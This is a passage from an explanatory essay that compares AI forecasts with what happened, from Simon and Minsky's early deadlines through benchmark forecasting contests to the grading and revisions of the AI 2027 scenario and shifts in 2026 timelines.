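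One remedy is to grade every dated prediction in a single document. Amodei made at least four in the Council talk. His forecast that AI would write 90% of code came true late. He also said AI may write essentially all code within a year, which did not happen. His prediction of Nobel-level models in two to four years is still open. The fourth, now almost forgotten, was that Anthropic's models may that year reach the company's third safety level, for systems that could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. That was roughly right. In May 2025, Anthropic applied that level's safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. The overall record is better than the 90% forecast alone suggests, though the two "may" statements count for little.

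Speakers also choose which of their predictions to recall. In the same talk, Amodei said that around 2019 he and his colleagues had predicted that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened, but a correct prediction recalled afterward is weak evidence of forecasting skill without a dated record of the forecaster's other predictions.

A third kind of selection determines who leads a lab. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to work at the companies scaling them up. The leaders of successful AI labs are largely people who bet on scaling early and turned out to be right. But in any large group of people with strong views, some would have been right, and those people now run the companies.

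Redwood Research fears that harsh grading will lead executives to stop making specific forecasts. That would be a loss, because the 90% forecast was precise enough for outsiders to show that it was late, while a phrase like "coming into view" is too vague to check.

### Predictions still open

| Speaker | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
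| Amodei | AI may do most or all of software engineers' work | July 2026–January 2027 |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 |
| Anthropic | Training one frontier model takes about five gigawatts of power | 2027 |
| Favaro and Clark | AI may handle tasks of several weeks | 2027 |
| Amodei | Nobel-level models that can do any remote work (70–80% confidence) | March 2027–March 2029 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
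| Hassabis | AGI (about even odds) | End of the decade |

The forecast about power is the easiest to check, because engineers can measure it. Amodei's January 2026 forecast at Davos about software engineers will be among the first to reach their deadlines. The labs' own records suggest that the outcome will come later than he predicted, since OpenAI's agents succeed without help only a quarter of the time at writing code for serving models.

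OpenAI's automated researcher is the most relevant to claims about self-improvement, and its definition is already changing. In October 2025, the goal was a researcher that could complete large projects independently. By March 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI planned a team of agents that could tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics. In September, OpenAI described a researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment. Pachocki had always said that people would set the goals, so the mention of supervision may only spell out what he meant. The change in fields is larger, because a system that advances machine learning but not biology would meet the September description but not the March one. OpenAI could settle the definition by publishing, well before 2028, which research projects the system should complete,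 how much help it may have, and which outside judge will assess it.

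## Predictions by researchers and forecasters since the 1950s

Researchers predicted dates for human-level AI long before today's labs existed, and most of those dates passed decades ago without AI reaching that level. Since 2021, however, AI has reached some benchmark scores years before forecasters expected.

### Simon, Minsky and the first deadlines

The 1955 proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College gave artificial intelligence its name. It suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the workshop as one of its five cases. Another is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 argument that early successes on simple problems would not carry over to hard ones, which held true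 for decades.

Herbert Simon, who attended the workshop, predicted with Allen Newell in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Both took about four times as long as predicted.

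Simon's broader forecast was less accurate. In 1965, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do." That deadline passed 41 years ago, and the forecast still hasn't come true. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said he was misquoted.

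### Ninety-five predictions in one database

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They reduced each to a single date, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If people keep giving that answer whatever the year, the predicted date gets a year later every year, which suggests that they answer more from habit than from evidence.

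The study became better known for its finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes the study's evidence that expertise is useless for predicting AI, but it doesn't show that experts predict AI well.

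Public predictions are also a biased sample. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives two plausible reasons why they lean early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Donald Michie's 1970s survey supports this. Most of the computer scientists he asked correctly expected that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction, giving it the same weight as one person's forecast.

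### The mathematics test that fell three years early

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, on which the best model then scored 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 forecast surprisingly bold and was not sure his own predicted range would have included it. In June 2022, a Google model scored 50.3%.

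The forecasters expected a gain of 0.7 in log-odds in the first year, and the actual gain was 2.6. They also expected a score of 57% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but the best model scored 68%. Both results were far outside what they had considered likely. Their forecasts for two computer vision tests were much closer. Steinhardt writes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that he and the experts he talked to also underestimated progress.

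AI researchers changed their forecasts soon afterward. AI Impacts has run large surveys asking researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061, and in 2022 they moved the date only to 2060. In the 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT came out, about 2,800 respondents moved it to 2047.

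The 2023 survey also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date for every task, although a machine that can do every task can also do every job. The difference in wording changed the date by more than opinion had shifted since 2016. The 13-year shift is good evidence that researchers had been surprised, but neither date deserves much confidence.

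### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* evaluates the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected very capable systems soon. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain the median forecaster expected. The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, where available.

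| Benchmark | Start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

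The only clear overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the benchmark may explain it. OpenAI's audit implies a realistic ceiling of about 84%, so reaching the forecast 88% would have required models to pass tests that legitimate solutions would often fail. Before that audit, Epoch AI had doubted that flawed problems were holding scores near 80%.

Forecasters did much worse at predicting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They underestimated it by almost half even though they were unusually optimistic about AI.

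Forecasts for 2026 have again been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 contest, published new predictions in mid-January. By early March, she considered her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon clearly too low, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had also expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of the year, but GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September. She also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought this prediction had failed, but on closer inspection the case was more ambiguous.

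Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 also looks too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR's November report on Anthropic implies that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, though METR would not have been surprised by an overall factor as low as 1.3.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of rapid self-improvement, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It was published in April 2025 with enough numbers to be graded later. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the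 scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Readers who took the scenario as the group's central estimate therefore thought the group expected faster progress than it did.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). For each quantity, it divided the actual pace of change by the pace in the scenario, then averaged the results by category. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

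| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over other labs | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Seven of the 15 graded numbers concern computing power, and weighting all 15 equally raises the average from 65% to 75%. The verdict on time horizons depends on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the group's underlying model but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the group's published graph, because the graph contained an error.

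The scenario takes about 21 months, from April 2025 to January 2027, to reach full automation of coding. At 65% of that pace, it would take 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and arrive in December 2027. In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead revised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At 75%, automated coding would arrive in August 2027. They judged the scenario's account of coding in early 2026 very accurate, but its account of mid-2026 less accurate because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

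One of the scenario's next predictions is likely to be wrong. Its underlying model projects an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. The longest METR had measured by spring was 3.1 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings, one about every seven weeks. At the usual 129 days per doubling, the horizon would be about 13 hours. METR has no measurements of the autumn's models, but they would have had to improve at an unprecedented rate to reach 120 hours.

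### Behind on average, ahead on one measure

Less than three months after the August grading, Mowshowitz wrote that progress was several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. A day later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it was five months ahead, though they had not regraded the whole scenario. Both judgments are about how much AI is speeding up AI research and rely on METR's report about Anthropic.

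In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimates imply that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. The speedup in software research alone would have to be larger than that, because part of overall progress comes from buying more chips. If better software and more computing power each contribute half of progress, making software research 1.9 times as fast makes overall progress (1.9 + 1)/2 = 1.45 times as fast. An overall factor of 1.7 requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast, which the scenario reaches only in 2027.

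Both assessments can be right because the August grade averages progress on many quantities since April 2025, while the November estimate describes the speed-up at one moment. Progress that has averaged 75% of the predicted pace can now be faster than predicted and still be behind schedule.

But the reversal depends on very little evidence. In August, the speed-up of research lagged much further behind the scenario than most other measures. It is now ahead of the scenario, mainly because of one assessment of one company, with much of the evidence redacted. If METR's lower acceleration factor of 1.4, which includes all developers, is correct, AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. On the same assumption about chips, software research would be 1.6 times as fast, and reality would still be behind the scenario.

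Lifland and colleagues nevertheless moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029.

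In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The group then kept only the model's simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and these put the superhuman researcher at about February 2027. That date is doubtful because the model had given the present situation such a low probability, and the group has not settled why it was wrong. One of the group's simpler extrapolations, which gives July or September 2027, uses a cut-down version of the same model. Two others extend trends in reported data. The trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated points to late 2027, and the trend in self-reported gains from AI points to mid-2028.

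### A year of changing minds

During 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had already drifted toward the longer timelines of FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had studied their models. In early 2026 they shortened their timelines again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Expectations in the wider field shifted in the same way. At the start of 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected strong AGI in July 2031, and a year later they expected it in November 2033, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice. Reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and code, but these gains had not carried over to tasks such as booking a flight. Analysts thought that over two-thirds of the models' improvement came from longer thinking time,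 which labs could not keep increasing without far more chips.

In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take a decade to work properly. In December, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer." The two remarks are partly compatible, though people often cite them as a complete reversal. An agent can transform programming years before it can do most jobs reliably.

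In late January 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded an explanation of why AGI timelines had lengthened, but in February it added an update saying they were short again. It guessed that opinion was overshooting, as it had the previous autumn, and that models might simply have crossed a threshold of usefulness. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports this reading, because it had risen at a steady rate since September 2024 while opinion shifted in both directions.

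Wiblin (2026), the podcast host who gave that explanation, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that his own timeline shortened by only about a year. In January, he would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, but by July he could imagine it. He also became much less worried about thinking time, because Redwood Research had found that when AI succeeded at METR's tasks, it cost only about 3% as much as a person, and that this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. His main reason for caution was AI's poor record at running real businesses. A café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent spent $16,000 of its $18,000 in two months and ordered 120 eggs that it had no way to cook.

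Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast much more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without that ability, and that labs need it even less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a lab mostly wants to know whether a method improves its models.

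The analogy is weaker for training methods, because agents need more compute to test them in large models than a computer needs to check a proof. Patel's change of mind is informative because he had been a prominent skeptic, but it isn't independent of the other changes that month, since he also cites METR's report.

Ege Erdil has seen the same events, but his median for full automation was still 2040 in the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel hosted. Erdil also gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 a chance of about 20%, which is consistent with thinking a much later one more likely.

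### Early about AGI and late about benchmarks

In the record so far, predicted dates seem to be too early for AGI and too late for benchmark scores. The pattern for AGI is partly an illusion, because no forecast of AGI can turn out to have been too late until AGI exists. If 100 forecasters had chosen dates spread evenly from 1970 to 2070, 56 of them would have been wrong by now, all by being too early, even if AGI arrived next year and the other 44 dates proved too late.

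Some of the error is real, though. Simon's 1965 forecast was at least 41 years too early. Michie's respondents and the researchers surveyed in 2022 mostly chose distant dates, and the 2022 group has since moved its estimate earlier. The claim that AGI forecasts come too early therefore fits famous individuals much better than surveys.

The second half of the pattern is also weaker than people remember. Forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH in 2022 and on broad measures in 2026, but their median forecasts for 2025 were roughly right, and they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The 2025 forecasts may have been better partly because forecasters had just seen what reasoning models could do.

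A forecaster can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still predict AGI too early, because the time until AGI also depends on how far away it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is 40 points away on some scale and expects progress of 10 points a year, and so predicts AGI in four years. If AI actually improves by 20 points a year but AGI is 160 points away, it will take eight years, four more than predicted.

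Chess is a clear case of researchers misjudging how close they were to general AI. Simon's generation regarded it as a test of general intelligence, but Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of moves and could do nothing else. Today's models are far more general, so they are surely closer to AGI, but the benchmarks don't measure how close. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected this later. Accurate predictions of the scores are therefore little reason to trust either group's date for AGI.

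Erdil's and Kokotajlo's predictions for 2027 go beyond coding benchmarks. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
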